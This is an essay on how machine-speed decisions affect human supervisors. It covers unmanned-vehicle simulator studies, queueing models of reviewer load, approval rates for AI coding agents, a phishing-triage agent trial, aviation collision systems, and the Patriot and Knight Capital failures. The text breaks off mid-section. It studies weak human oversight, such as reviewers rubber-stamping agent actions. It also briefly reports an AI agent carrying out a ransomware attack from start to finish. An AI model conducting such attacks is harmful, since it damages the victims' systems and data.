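# How machine-speed decisions affect the people who supervise automated systems

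## What it means to supervise a system that decides faster than people

In supervisory control, a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes while automation carries out the work. Satellite controllers, plant operators and programmers who direct AI agents all work this way for at least part of the day. *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012) describes a typical case from a simulator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). One operator uses a map to supervise a small mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles, including an armed aircraft, that search an area for hidden targets and track the ones they find. The operator identifies targets from camera imagery, answers chat messages from a command center and approves every weapon launch. Meanwhile, a planning algorithm works out which tasks the fleet should take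 on, and it can produce a new schedule within seconds. When a new schedule scores better than the current one, a button turns green and a tone sounds. The operator can then open a screen that shows the two schedules side by side, and accept, reject or try to change the new one.

Whether this system is fast depends on what is measured. Its decision rate, meaning how often the automation makes or revises a decision whether or not anyone is told, is high, with a new schedule every few seconds. Its prompt interval, the time between requests that the operator look at a new plan, is much longer because the experimenters limited notifications to one every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Its response window, the time a person has to act before a decision takes effect or the chance passes, has no fixed end. The vehicles continue with the last plan the operator approved, and they can swap tasks among themselves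 without asking, but the plan becomes more outdated the longer the operator takes to respond.

Other systems combine the three speeds differently. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) mentions online advertising auctions, where software bids against software and the exchange settles each sale in milliseconds. Nobody could approve single bids at that rate, so people have to supervise through budgets, limits and later reports, and the prompts they receive may be days apart. A cockpit warning of ice in the carburetor may stay dark for months, but once it lights up, the pilot has to act before the engine fails. An AI programming agent that asks permission before each command may interrupt its user hundreds of times a day, but it can wait as long as the user likes for an answer. So a designer can often change one of these speeds without changing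 the others, for instance by letting a planner revise its schedule every second but update the operator only once a minute.

### Three roles for the person

The operator in the MIT simulator cannot steer any vehicle by hand. Clare (2013), in *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, describes the operator's job as having changed from pilot to mission manager. A human operator is still needed because planning algorithms are brittle. They account only for the variables their designers thought important, which often leave out weather, breakdowns and new orders.

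Designers choose how much control a supervisor has. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) describe ten levels of automation, from a person who does everything unaided to a computer that acts alone. At one of the middle levels, the computer recommends a single option, which the person may accept or replace with another. At a higher level, the computer acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. For fast systems, it helps to distinguish three roles. An approver must authorize a decision before it takes effect, a person with a timed veto can block it only within a set period, and a reviewer checks finished work and corrects or undoes it.

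These roles differ most in what happens when the person does nothing. If an approver is busy, the decision waits, which is safe if delay does no harm. If a person with a veto is busy, the action goes through. A reviewer's response window lasts as long as the action can still be reversed, which may be weeks for a draft report and no time at all for a missile. A short response window therefore causes approvers to miss opportunities and people with a veto to let mistakes through.

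One person may hold more than one role in a day. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a company account of how customers use its programming agent Claude Code, describes an engineer who runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks in when necessary. An automated check replaces most of the permission prompts. For work that affects other teams, the same engineer goes back to reviewing each step before it happens. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the example of the self-driving company Nuro, where agents work through the night and hand over finished code changes in the morning. The agents there decide no more slowly, but the time between prompts has grown from seconds to hours.

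### Utilization, and why queues grow

Requests take time to handle, and the usual measure of this load is utilization, the share of time an operator is busy with tasks. To calculate it, take each kind of task, multiply how often it arrives (λ) by how long it takes to handle (τ), and add up the results:

U = λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + λ₃τ₃ + …

Suppose every task takes 12 seconds. In two minutes, an operator gets two images to identify, one chat message and, if prompts arrive every 30 seconds, four requests to look at a new plan. That is 84 seconds of work, or 70% utilization. Utilization would be 40% with prompts every 120 seconds and 90% with prompts every 20 seconds. With prompts every 15 seconds, it would reach 110%, and the backlog would grow until the shift ended.

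Trouble starts well short of that point, because tasks bunch. When several arrive together some of them have to wait, and the operator can clear the backlog only in the time that new arrivals leave free. At 50% utilization, a backlog of one minute's work takes about two minutes to clear. At 95% it takes twenty. The simplest mathematical model has a single server, with arrivals and handling times that vary at random, and for this case MIT OpenCourseWare's *M/M/1 Queue* derives the average number of tasks waiting or in hand as

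L = ρ / (1 − ρ)

where ρ is utilization. That gives 0.7 tasks at 40%, 2.3 at 70%, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. The average time from arrival to completion is the handling time divided by (1 − ρ), so the 12-second tasks above would take 20 seconds, 40 seconds and two minutes at the three prompt intervals of 120, 30 and 20 seconds. Now give every task a response window of one minute. In this model about 5% of tasks miss it at 40% utilization, 22% at 70% and 61% at 90%. Prompts on a fixed timer bunch less than random arrivals do, so a real operator would fare somewhat better, but the curve bends the same way.

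*SARC* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, treats the cases that agents refer to human operators as a queue. Its design rule compares the expected wait with the time in which someone can still undo the action. If the wait is longer, oversight is too slow however diligent the operators are, and the system must treat the action as refused. Stricter referral requirements add cases to the queue, and when operators are near full capacity, this lengthens the wait for every case.

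Average handling time does not settle the matter either. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a more general formula to people who review AI output:

W = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × m

Here W is the average wait before anyone looks at a task, m is the mean handling time, and c² measures variation in handling times as their variance divided by the square of their mean. If every task takes equally long, c² is 0 and the middle factor is one half. If most tasks are quick and a few are very long, so that c² is 4, the factor is 2.5 and the wait is five times as long at the same utilization. Bartolucci and Vivo think AI assistance tends to produce the second pattern, because most drafts need only a quick check but an occasional missed error later needs a long repair. The queue can therefore get longer even when the average handling time falls.

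Experiments and simulations with unmanned vehicles support the general point that waiting hurts performance. In *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) found in an experiment with 74 participants that vehicles waited longer when operator utilization was higher. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* reports that estimates of how many aircraft one person can control fall by up to 67% when the simulation includes such waits. Most of the delay came from operators losing their grasp of the situation, which calculations based only on arrivals and handling times leave out.

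Utilization is a rough measure in other ways too. As Clare points out, it counts every busy second as equally demanding and watching the screen as no work. Clare also cites earlier experiments in which performance began to fall above roughly 70% utilization. The queue formulas also assume that every job is finished properly, but people can leave a request unanswered or spend two seconds on it instead of twelve. Bartolucci and Vivo show that this can be rational under congestion, since each minute of checking delays everything else in the line. Skipped and rushed checks lower measured utilization, so an operator who has stopped checking appears to have a manageable workload.

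### Compliance, reliance and trust

Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes between compliance and reliance, two ways operators respond to an alerting system. Compliance means acting on an alert or recommendation, while reliance means taking no action when the system gives none. A pilot who turns on the carburetor heat as soon as the ice warning lights up is complying, and one who leaves it off because the light is dark is relying.

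Compliance and reliance can change independently. If an ice detector never misses ice but often lights up in dry air, the pilot may become slow to act on the light after enough false alarms, and compliance falls. But the pilot would still be right to leave the engine alone while the light is off, so reliance can stay as high as before. A detector that seldom gives a false alarm but misses half the ice should lower reliance and leave compliance high. A single score for how much someone uses the automation would hide this difference.

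Trust is an attitude, while compliance and reliance are behaviors. Clare uses the definition from the researchers Lee and See, who describe trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. For an operator, this means expecting the automation to do its job well. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Too much trust leads people to accept bad plans, and too little leads them to spend time reworking good ones.

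Supervisors' behavior can be a poor measure of how much they trust a system. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to permit AI agents to do, described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when a deadline pressed. Anyone counting approvals would have seen high compliance and might have inferred growing confidence in the agent, but habit, fatigue or the wish to get on with the work would produce the same record. People can also rely heavily on a system they distrust. In the MIT simulator, an operator who thinks poorly of the planner must still use it because there is no other way to direct the fleet.

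### How to tell whether supervision is working

The most direct evidence is the result of the mission. Clare and colleagues recorded the share of the area that the vehicles searched, the share of targets they found, how much of the time they kept targets under track and how many hostile targets they destroyed. Researchers also count errors, time operators' responses, calculate the override rate (how often people reject what the system recommends) and ask operators to rate their trust, confidence or workload. These measures can disagree. When Clare grouped 60 simulated missions by how much ground the vehicles had covered, operators in the group with the most coverage reported less satisfaction with the planner's schedules than those in the group with the least. Satisfaction is only a stand-in for trust, but the finding is a reason to be wary of treating a high trust rating as a success in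 itself.

Approval and override rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Suppose that 3% of an agent's requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 97% of the requests, but so would a reviewer who paid no attention and rejected 3% at random. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. The same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they are evidently willing to refuse when the question seems worth their time. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so users were right to approve them.

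Telling a careful reviewer from a careless one requires knowing which requests deserved a refusal, and the surest way to know is to plant some. Anthropic had an outside firm do this with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The company was arguing for replacing the prompts with its own automated check, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so the exact figure may not carry over to working developers. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a high approval rate reflects careful reading. Automation bias is psychologists' term for accepting an automated recommendation without looking for evidence against it.

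*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) concludes that an agent has more autonomy than the firm's policy states when approval is a formality. It recommends that firms record how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal, and test whether reviewers notice planted errors, with the test actions blocked before they can do damage. For the role of reviewer, Reid and colleagues suggest choosing some completed jobs, asking reviewers to reconstruct what happened and where someone could have stepped in, and scoring the answers for accuracy and time.

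Those who favor speed argue that when circumstances keep changing, a new plan is better than an outdated one, and that a machine that waits for people wastes much of its capacity. Others argue that operators become overloaded, because frequent requests to review new plans take time and attention away from the rest of the job. Others instead blame uninformative alerts, arguing that people stop responding because so many alerts repeat or prove false, even when they have time to respond. Critics of repeated reassignment point to the time and effort people lose, and the errors they make, each time they switch tasks or plans. There is also a worry that people will keep approving decisions that arrive faster than anyone can check them.

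## The case for faster decisions and more frequent replanning

A schedule can stop fitting when a road closes, a target moves or a vehicle breaks down. If news arrives at random moments and a planner revises the schedule every T minutes, each item waits T/2 minutes on average before it affects the plan. The average wait is half an hour with hourly replanning and five minutes with replanning every ten minutes. The difference matters most when opportunities are short. If a target stays within reach for 20 minutes after someone spots it, an hourly schedule will catch it only one time in three (20/60), while a ten-minute schedule will catch it every time, as long as a vehicle is free. Further cuts to the interval save less time. Going from ten minutes to one saves four and a half minutes of average delay, and going from one minute to one second saves less than half a minute more.

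People cannot redo large schedules at that pace. There are more than a billion ways to divide ten tasks among four vehicles and order each vehicle's tasks (10! × 286), and with twenty tasks the number has 22 digits. An experienced dispatcher can find a decent schedule by rule of thumb, ignoring nearly all of these options, but cannot start again each time a truck runs late, as software can. The parcel carrier UPS at first used its routing program to set the order of a driver's stops before the driver left. When it began recalculating routes during the day, as traffic and pickup requests changed, it reported a further saving of two to four miles per driver. That figure is a company average, not the result of a controlled trial, but it is the kind of gain we would expect from more frequent replanning.

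When a person has to review each new plan, the shortest interval is not necessarily the best. In *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, Hart (2010) reports that operators in the MIT simulator performed best with prompts every 45 seconds, rather than every 30 or 120. Fresher plans thus had an advantage over the two-minute interval, but that advantage ended before 30 seconds. Supporters of faster decisions can accept this result because their argument concerns the decision rate, which designers can raise without prompting the operator more often. The argument does assume that the benefits of a new plan outweigh the drawbacks of switching to it.

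### When an opponent sets the pace

A stronger version of the argument is that waiting for a person's approval is itself dangerous when the opponent is fast. In *Alert Fatigue Was the Old Problem. Decision Latency Is the New One*, Badlani and Bansal (2026), who build security systems for software companies, identify the weak point as the time between an alert and an authorized response, which they call decision latency. In their experience, the software detects the intrusion and gathers the background information, and then everything stops until someone decides what to do.

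The security company CrowdStrike reports that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to spread from the first machine they entered, and 27 seconds in the fastest case. In JadePuffer, a ransomware operation that an AI agent carried out from beginning to end, the agent found another way in within 31 seconds of a failed login attempt. Companies that sell security products produced these numbers and have an interest in alarming their customers. If the numbers are accurate, a person has time to decide how to respond to an average intrusion, provided the alert does not spend most of the 29 minutes in a queue, but not to the fastest ones.

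An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, extends the argument to war using the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a model of combat often used in military planning. The article argues that AI can shorten the first two steps to almost nothing, but that the whole cycle runs at human speed as long as a person decides, so an adversary willing to leave people out would be faster by orders of magnitude. The article's main evidence comes from computer security, where an industry tracker measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that uses it. That time fell to about a year around 2021, to a month in 2025 and to a day in 2026. If a defender sends every proposed repair to a reviewer while attackers need only minutes, the review may cause the defender to lose.

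The author wants autonomy for some decisions but not all. Repairing a flaw in an isolated system differs from choosing targets for a lethal strike, and the author calls for rules that separate actions people can undo from those they cannot. The article also argues that human review delays an operation without protecting it if reviewers under time pressure merely approve what the machine proposes.

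This is a good argument against slow and empty review, but an incomplete one for speed, because it counts only the losses from acting too late. Software that cuts off the defender's own servers after a false alarm causes the kind of disruption an attacker would want. The value of speed therefore depends on how often the fast response is right and how much damage it does when it is wrong, and neither the tracker nor the intrusion times measure that.

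Badlani and Bansal would deal with wrong responses by sorting actions according to how hard they are to undo. Machines would look up suspicious addresses, collect logs and triage alerts on their own. People would still decide whether to cut a production server off from the network or revoke an administrator's credentials. An agent would start in what they call shadow mode, recommending actions without taking them, then gain authority over one type of alert at a time as its record justified it.

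The rule is sensible, but it does not solve the hardest cases. Cutting off the server might stop an intruder, which looking up an address does not do, but a person still has to make that decision, so a 27-second attack could still succeed. A company can avoid this problem only by making its strong responses easier to reverse. Badlani and Bansal point out that reversibility depends on the surroundings: revoking credentials causes little disruption where a system reissues them automatically, but is practically irreversible where staff need a support ticket and two working days to restore access.

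### What a trial of a security agent measured

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes Microsoft's randomized trial of one such division of labor. The trial tested Microsoft's own product, an AI agent that sorts emails employees have reported as possible phishing, meaning attempts to trick them into giving away passwords or money. Most reported emails are harmless. Microsoft's experts graded 93 of them for the trial and found that 11 were malicious.

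The trial had 167 security analysts from outside the company, each of whom classified 25 emails. A control group of 52 worked without the agent and saw their emails in random order. For another 56, the agent put the emails it suspected first and gave a verdict and a short explanation for each email. The remaining 59 saw their emails in the same order but did not know that an AI had arranged them. Part of everyone's pay depended on speed and accuracy. The agent made no mistakes on the 93 emails, so Bono created some by attaching a "harmless" verdict and a plausible explanation to malicious emails and doing the reverse with harmless ones. Every queue contained one error of each kind.

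Bono estimates that analysts with the agent find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as those without it. He attributes 83% of the gain to a shorter queue and 17% to the agent's verdicts and explanations. The product normally closes the reports it considers harmless, so no analyst sees them. In the trial, analysts classified every email, and those with the agent spent an average of 51 seconds on each, against 57 seconds in the control group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Bono then calculated how they would have done if they had skipped the emails the agent cleared. If 12 reports in 100 are malicious and the agent is always right, analysts have 12 emails to read instead of 100. The ratio falls to 3.1 under less favorable assumptions, in which 20% of reports are malicious and the agent misses a fifth of them and is wrong about a fifth of those it flags.

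A threefold gain in productivity is still large, but the trial shows less clearly what the organization gives up for it. The control group caught 79% of the malicious emails. With an agent that misses a fifth of them, the analysts who used it would have caught 70%. After adjustment for experience, the gap was four percentage points and not statistically significant. Bono concludes that the productivity gain does not reduce protection. That conclusion is too strong, because a trial of this size could easily fail to detect a loss of several points.

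The planted errors show where such a loss would come from. When the agent had wrongly marked a malicious email as harmless, analysts who saw its verdict missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the control group. Bono treats this as a further reason not to show people the cleared emails, since they would mostly agree with the agent anyway. But the control group, which saw no verdicts, caught about five out of six of these errors. To keep that protection, an organization could give analysts a sample of cleared emails with the verdicts removed.

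Few security teams read everything, however. Badlani and Bansal cite a survey of 1,450 practitioners in which 63% of alerts went unaddressed. If analysts would otherwise never finish the queue, letting the agent clear the reports it classifies as harmless is probably worthwhile even at 80% accuracy. The analysts also responded to the emails it flagged as one would hope. They spent longer on malicious emails than the control group did, and they were not significantly more likely to misjudge harmless emails that the agent had wrongly flagged, although both groups were wrong about half the time.

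### Less time than a person needs

In aviation, the time available to respond can be shorter than the time a person needs to notice, decide and act. Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses their distance and altitude to work out whether one of them is on course to come dangerously close. The pilots first get a traffic advisory, which prompts them to look for the other aircraft. If the danger continues, they get a resolution advisory, usually some 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. This is an order such as "climb" or "descend", with a vertical speed to aim for, and TCAS leaves the pilots to carry it out. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew gets an order to go up and the other to go down.

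The standard calculation allows the pilot five seconds to react. From level flight, an aircraft that accelerates at a quarter of the force of gravity then needs another 3.1 seconds to reach the required 1,500 feet per minute. About eight seconds therefore pass before the maneuver is fully under way, and a discussion with air traffic control would use up the remaining time. The rules therefore leave very little to judgment. IATA and EUROCONTROL's *Performance assessment of pilot compliance to TCAS using FDM* states that pilots must disengage the autopilot and follow the advisory promptly, even if a controller has told them to do something else. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, the crew of a Russian airliner followed a controller's instruction to descend, although TCAS was instructing them to climb. They collided with a cargo jet whose crew was following a TCAS instruction to descend, and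 71 people died.

Pilots often fail to follow these orders correctly. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, drawn from a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace. When pilots were ordered to climb or descend, no more than 33% of their responses were correct when checked after 8, 12 or 16 seconds.

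Michalski and Drozdowski scored the responses in two ways. The first method compares the aircraft's vertical speed with fixed thresholds, and it found that about half of the crews who got a climb or descend order did not reach the required rate. FlightGlobal reported that, across all first advisories, this method scored 38% of responses after eight seconds as correct, nearly 24% as not following the advisory and 33% as opposite to it. Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that it overcounts opposite responses, because an aircraft that was descending fast when the order to climb came may still be sinking eight seconds later, even if the pilot reacted on time. Their second method accounts for the starting speed, the reaction time and the limits on acceleration. It scored around 5% of responses to climb and descend orders as opposite, and about 40% as in the right direction but too weak.

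So most of these pilots were probably trying to comply, but many responded late or gently. The study did not investigate why. Some may have had the other aircraft in sight and seen no danger. Correct responses increased the vertical distance between the aircraft, so pilots who responded late or gently lost some of the protection that TCAS offers. Manufacturers have responded by automating part of the pilot's task. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* presents a function that connects TCAS to the autopilot and the flight director, the display that guides the pilot's steering, so that the aircraft can fly the maneuver itself.

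Fighter aircraft have gone further by letting software take control to prevent a crash. Their pilots can lose consciousness in hard turns, lose track of which way is up, or concentrate so closely on a target that they fly into the ground. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, an Air Force Research Laboratory article. A warning can't help an unconscious pilot, so the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) acts without waiting for approval. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* explains that the software combines the aircraft's position and performance with a digital map of the terrain and continually predicts whether a collision is imminent. If it is, the software waits until the last instant, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override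 the maneuver.

Waiting until the last instant to act keeps a ground-collision avoidance system out of the pilot's way. A pilot who is awake and aware of the ground will normally have pulled up already, so the software seldom interferes with deliberate low flying. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the US Air Force's fighters, requires the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision.

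The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system has a good record. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports the manufacturer's count of at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved. One of the pilots was a student who passed out during training with the Arizona Air National Guard and came round when the aircraft was already recovering. There is no control group, but it is hard to imagine what else would have saved an unconscious pilot in a dive. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes in the F-16. This is the developer's projection, and the count of saves cannot confirm it because it leaves out the crashes that still happened.

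Auto GCAS is the clearest case for letting a machine act at its own speed, but speed is only part of why it succeeds. Flying into a hillside is never the better option, the correct response is nearly always the same, and the pilot regains control within seconds. A false alarm startles the pilot, and the aircraft loses some speed or position. Few decisions in a security team or a delivery fleet are as simple.

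### Too little to do

Fast automation could also do harm by leaving its supervisors idle. Supporters of frequent replanning sometimes count the activity it gives supervisors as a benefit in itself, because someone who seldom has to act may not be paying attention when action is needed. The idea has a long history in psychology, where the Yerkes-Dodson law describes performance as highest at a moderate level of arousal and lower on both sides.

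Hart tested the low-workload end of that curve by stretching the MIT simulator's ten-minute missions to four hours. The vehicles moved at a tenth of their original speed, and one new target became available each hour. The 30 participants worked three to a room, each on a separate mission, with food, phones, magazines and the internet within reach. The system prompted them to look at a new plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They needed to be busy for less than 2% of the mission.

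Video recordings showed that participants gave the screen their full attention for 34% of the time, divided their attention for 22% and ignored the mission for the remaining 44%. One participant slept for nearly half an hour. Full attention declined until the third hour and then leveled off.

Lower attention did not consistently lead to worse performance. More than a third of the participants destroyed both hostile targets in their mission, while five participants destroyed none. In the busier ten-minute experiment, everyone destroyed at least one of the five hostile targets, but nobody destroyed them all. The comparison is rough because the missions differed so much in length and number of targets, but it suggests that a quiet job makes results more variable without necessarily making them worse. People also coped in different ways. The best performer was focused on the screen 75% of the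 time and hardly spoke. The runner-up spent about two hours arguing about politics with another participant but turned back to the mission some 42 times an hour.

Participants prompted every ten minutes were no busier overall than those prompted every half hour, because everyone invented extra work, such as ordering additional searches or asking for new plans. On average, they kept themselves busy 11% of the time. Those who did more found and destroyed targets sooner, but their vehicles tracked targets less well. Each additional percentage point of busy time went with a drop of about 0.6 points in tracking, apparently because the operators kept interrupting a planner that was better left alone. The experiment gives a reason to worry about supervisors with nothing to do, but no reason to think that asking them to approve plans more often would solve the problem.

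### Two fast systems that went wrong

If a machine acts before people can check its decisions, they can't catch its mistakes in time. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries, which defend against missiles and aircraft, shot down two friendly planes. They hit a British Tornado on March 23, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on April 2, killing its pilot.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot system's performance in a report summary published in January 2005. It found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That suits a heavy missile attack, when nobody has time to deliberate, but in this war Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken just one sortie in 10,000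 for a missile, it would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones.

The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, published in 2004, describes how one such error happened. The aircraft was descending toward its base in Kuwait when the Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The classification criteria had to cover many missiles from around the world and were very broad. The Tornado's identification equipment, which had probably lost power, did not answer the battery's electronic query. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defense. The inquiry judged that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

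No person approved the individual decisions in the other case. Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US stocks, began using new code on August 1, 2012, in the software that sent orders to the exchanges. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's order of October 2013, a technician had failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. On that server, a signal meant for the new code activated an old function that Knight had not used since 2003, and the function kept sending orders without registering that the customers' orders had already been filled. In about 45 minutes, the system turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. Knight lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

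Knight's staff had a chance to prevent this before the market opened, when an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error. But Knight had not set these messages up as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Engineers had a chance to limit the damage after trading began, but they tried to solve the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function on those servers too.

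Defenders of fast automation reply that speed was not the real cause of either disaster, and that better testing and ordinary safeguards would have prevented both. This is largely right for Knight. The firm did not require a second technician to check the installation, had not retested the old function after changing related code, and had no automatic control that compared its positions with its capital. Any of these measures could have prevented the loss or kept it small. But human monitoring was also too slow. Knight's position monitor depended on people watching it, and with the firm losing $10 million a minute, they could not understand the fault quickly enough to contain it. During those 45 minutes, Knight needed an automatic safeguard that could stop trading as fast as the router could trade.

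The reply fits the Patriot less well. Narrower criteria and reliable identification equipment would have helped. The Defense Science Board wanted better identification, but it also called for more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. If the inquiry was right that a short wait would have exposed the error, haste was part of the cause in the Tornado's case. Against a real missile, the Patriot crew might have died if they had waited that long. Commanders can learn from testing how often the software makes each kind of mistake, but they still have to choose which mistake to risk. How long a crew should wait depends on how many missiles and friendly aircraft are in the sky that day.

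## The view that frequent replanning overloads the supervisor

The Patriot crew had about a minute for one decision. Supervisors can also run short of time when no single decision is urgent, because requests keep arriving while they have other work to do. Comparing two schedules for ten seconds is easy, but doing it twice a minute takes a third of an operator's time, and targets and messages keep coming. On the overload view, performance can therefore fall even when the new plans are good.

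If this view is right, frequent replanning should harm operators who are already busy the most, and taking away other work should help as much as spacing out the prompts. Much of the direct evidence comes from the MIT simulator, and it supports some parts of the view better than others.

### What the fleet does without asking

The simulator's full name is the Onboard Planning System for UVs (unmanned vehicles) Supporting Expeditionary Reconnaissance and Surveillance, or OPS-USERS. Clare describes a fleet made up of a fixed-wing aircraft, a rotary-wing aircraft, a boat and an armed aircraft. The first three search the area for moving targets. When a vehicle finds one, the operator looks at the image, labels the target hostile, friendly or unknown, and gives it a high, medium or low priority. The vehicles follow hostile targets until the operator approves a missile launch. They keep returning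 to unknown targets, which the operator can relabel if a message from the command center identifies them.

The operator approves a list of tasks in order of priority, and the vehicles divide the tasks among themselves by a procedure modeled on a market, without a central computer planning for the whole fleet. Each vehicle works out the best plan for itself and shares information with the others. The vehicles also choose their own search paths and return to base for fuel. According to Clare and colleagues, they could carry out their plans even if they lost all contact with the operator.

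When the operator responds to a prompt, the screen for comparing plans shows three shapes: gray for the current schedule, green for the planner's proposal and blue for a working version that the operator can change. Each shape shows how much of the map the vehicles would search and what share of the high-, medium- and low-priority tasks they would carry out. The operator can accept the proposal almost at a glance, or drag a task that the planner left out into the blue shape. The planner then tries to build a schedule around that task, perhaps at the expense of others. The time spent on a prompt therefore depends heavily on the operator.

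Operators need these tools because the planner is shortsighted and tends to neglect remote parts of the map. An operator can correct this by creating search tasks there. Clare measured the value of this guidance by comparing operators who could intervene as they liked with one who accepted every proposal and created no search tasks. In that one operator's 20-minute mission, the vehicles covered 56% of the area. In an experiment with 30 participants who were free to intervene, the vehicles covered 62% on average, and 77% in the 11 best missions out of 60. Cummings, How and colleagues report gains of up to 50% from human guidance in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, though not on tasks that need fast and precise calculation. If overload stops operators from giving this guidance, the operation loses that benefit.

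### Prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds

In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) varied how often the simulator prompted operators to replan, using intervals of 30, 45 and 120 seconds. The intervals controlled only the prompts. Operators could ignore a prompt or open the comparison of plans at any time without one.

Rapid replanning raised the operators' workload, which the researchers measured as utilization, and the whole system's performance fell. However, operators did best when prompted every 45 seconds rather than every 120, so fewer prompts are not always better.

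In surveys after the missions, about 35% of participants expressed frustration with the planner. Some wrote that they could not tell what it was doing, or that its priorities differed from their own. Overload may have made this worse, but someone who disagrees with a planner's priorities would be annoyed even if the prompts were infrequent. The team later let operators change those priorities during a mission. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues found that this raised operators' confidence but made no significant difference to mission performance.

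At least a third of the operators ignored the preset intervals, and most could not wait the full 120 seconds before they looked at a new plan. Operators who followed the prompts performed better and had a lower workload than those who ignored them and replanned rapidly on their own initiative. The rapid replanning made operators busier and, Cummings and colleagues conclude, left the vehicles less able to work at full capacity. Operators with video game experience tended to cooperate more with the planner and do better, while those with a poor opinion of unmanned aircraft tended to do worse.

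Part of the harm therefore came from what operators chose to do, which weakens the case against fast prompts. The experimenters set the prompt intervals, so a difference between intervals is probably an effect of the prompts, but the operators decided whether to follow them. An operator whose mission is already going badly may replan repeatedly to try to rescue it, in which case poor performance causes rapid replanning as much as it results from it.

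Frequent replanning can also do harm in ways that don't depend on the operator's workload. Clare notes that some decentralized planning methods need time to settle after an intervention. If an operator sends a new list of tasks before the vehicles have acted on the last one, the vehicles lose time even if the operator is fresh and attentive. A later experiment, in which operators could adjust the interval between prompts, supports this. Clare and colleagues found that operators whose missions began with prompts every 30 seconds located the fewest targets, although they were no busier than the rest. The 2010 experiment is therefore good evidence that replanning can be too frequent, but weaker evidence that overload is the reason.

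### The time that prompts take

A worked example shows when overload is plausible at all. In a demanding version of the mission, operators spent roughly 45% of their time identifying targets, approving launches and handling messages. Suppose that each look at a new plan takes 10 seconds (an assumption, for the sake of the example) and that operators respond to every prompt. With prompts every T seconds, utilization is

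U = 0.45 + 10 / T

which comes to about 78% with prompts every 30 seconds, 67% with prompts every 45 seconds and 53% with prompts every 120 seconds. The table adds the results for operators with less and more of other work.

| Time spent on other tasks | Prompts every 30 seconds | Prompts every 45 seconds | Prompts every 120 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 53% | 42% | 28% |
| 45% | 78% | 67% | 53% |
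| 60% | 93% | 82% | 68% |

If performance begins to suffer at 70% utilization, as earlier studies suggest, the shortest safe interval between prompts is the review time divided by the share of time left below that limit. For an operator who takes 10 seconds to review a plan and spends 45% of the time on other tasks, that is 10 / 0.25, or 40 seconds. The interval falls to 20 seconds if other tasks take 20% of the time and rises to 100 seconds if they take 60%. It also rises in proportion to review time. With other tasks at 45%, the operator needs 60 seconds between prompts if each plan takes 15 seconds to review, but only 20 seconds if each takes 5. The safe interval therefore depends on the job, and making plans easier to compare may help as much as halving the number of prompts.

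A long interval between prompts reduces an operator's workload only if the operator waits for them. In the example, an operator who gets a prompt every 120 seconds but opens the comparison every 30 seconds has a utilization of 78%, not 53%.

### Busier operators who did no worse

In 2011, Clare and Cummings reported an experiment that came close to the middle row of the table. Each of 31 operators carried out two ten-minute missions, one with prompts every 30 seconds and one every 45 seconds. The researchers randomized the order and balanced it across participants. They made the missions harder than the 20-minute missions described above, with twice as many targets, vehicles that moved five times as fast, and 71% more chat messages.

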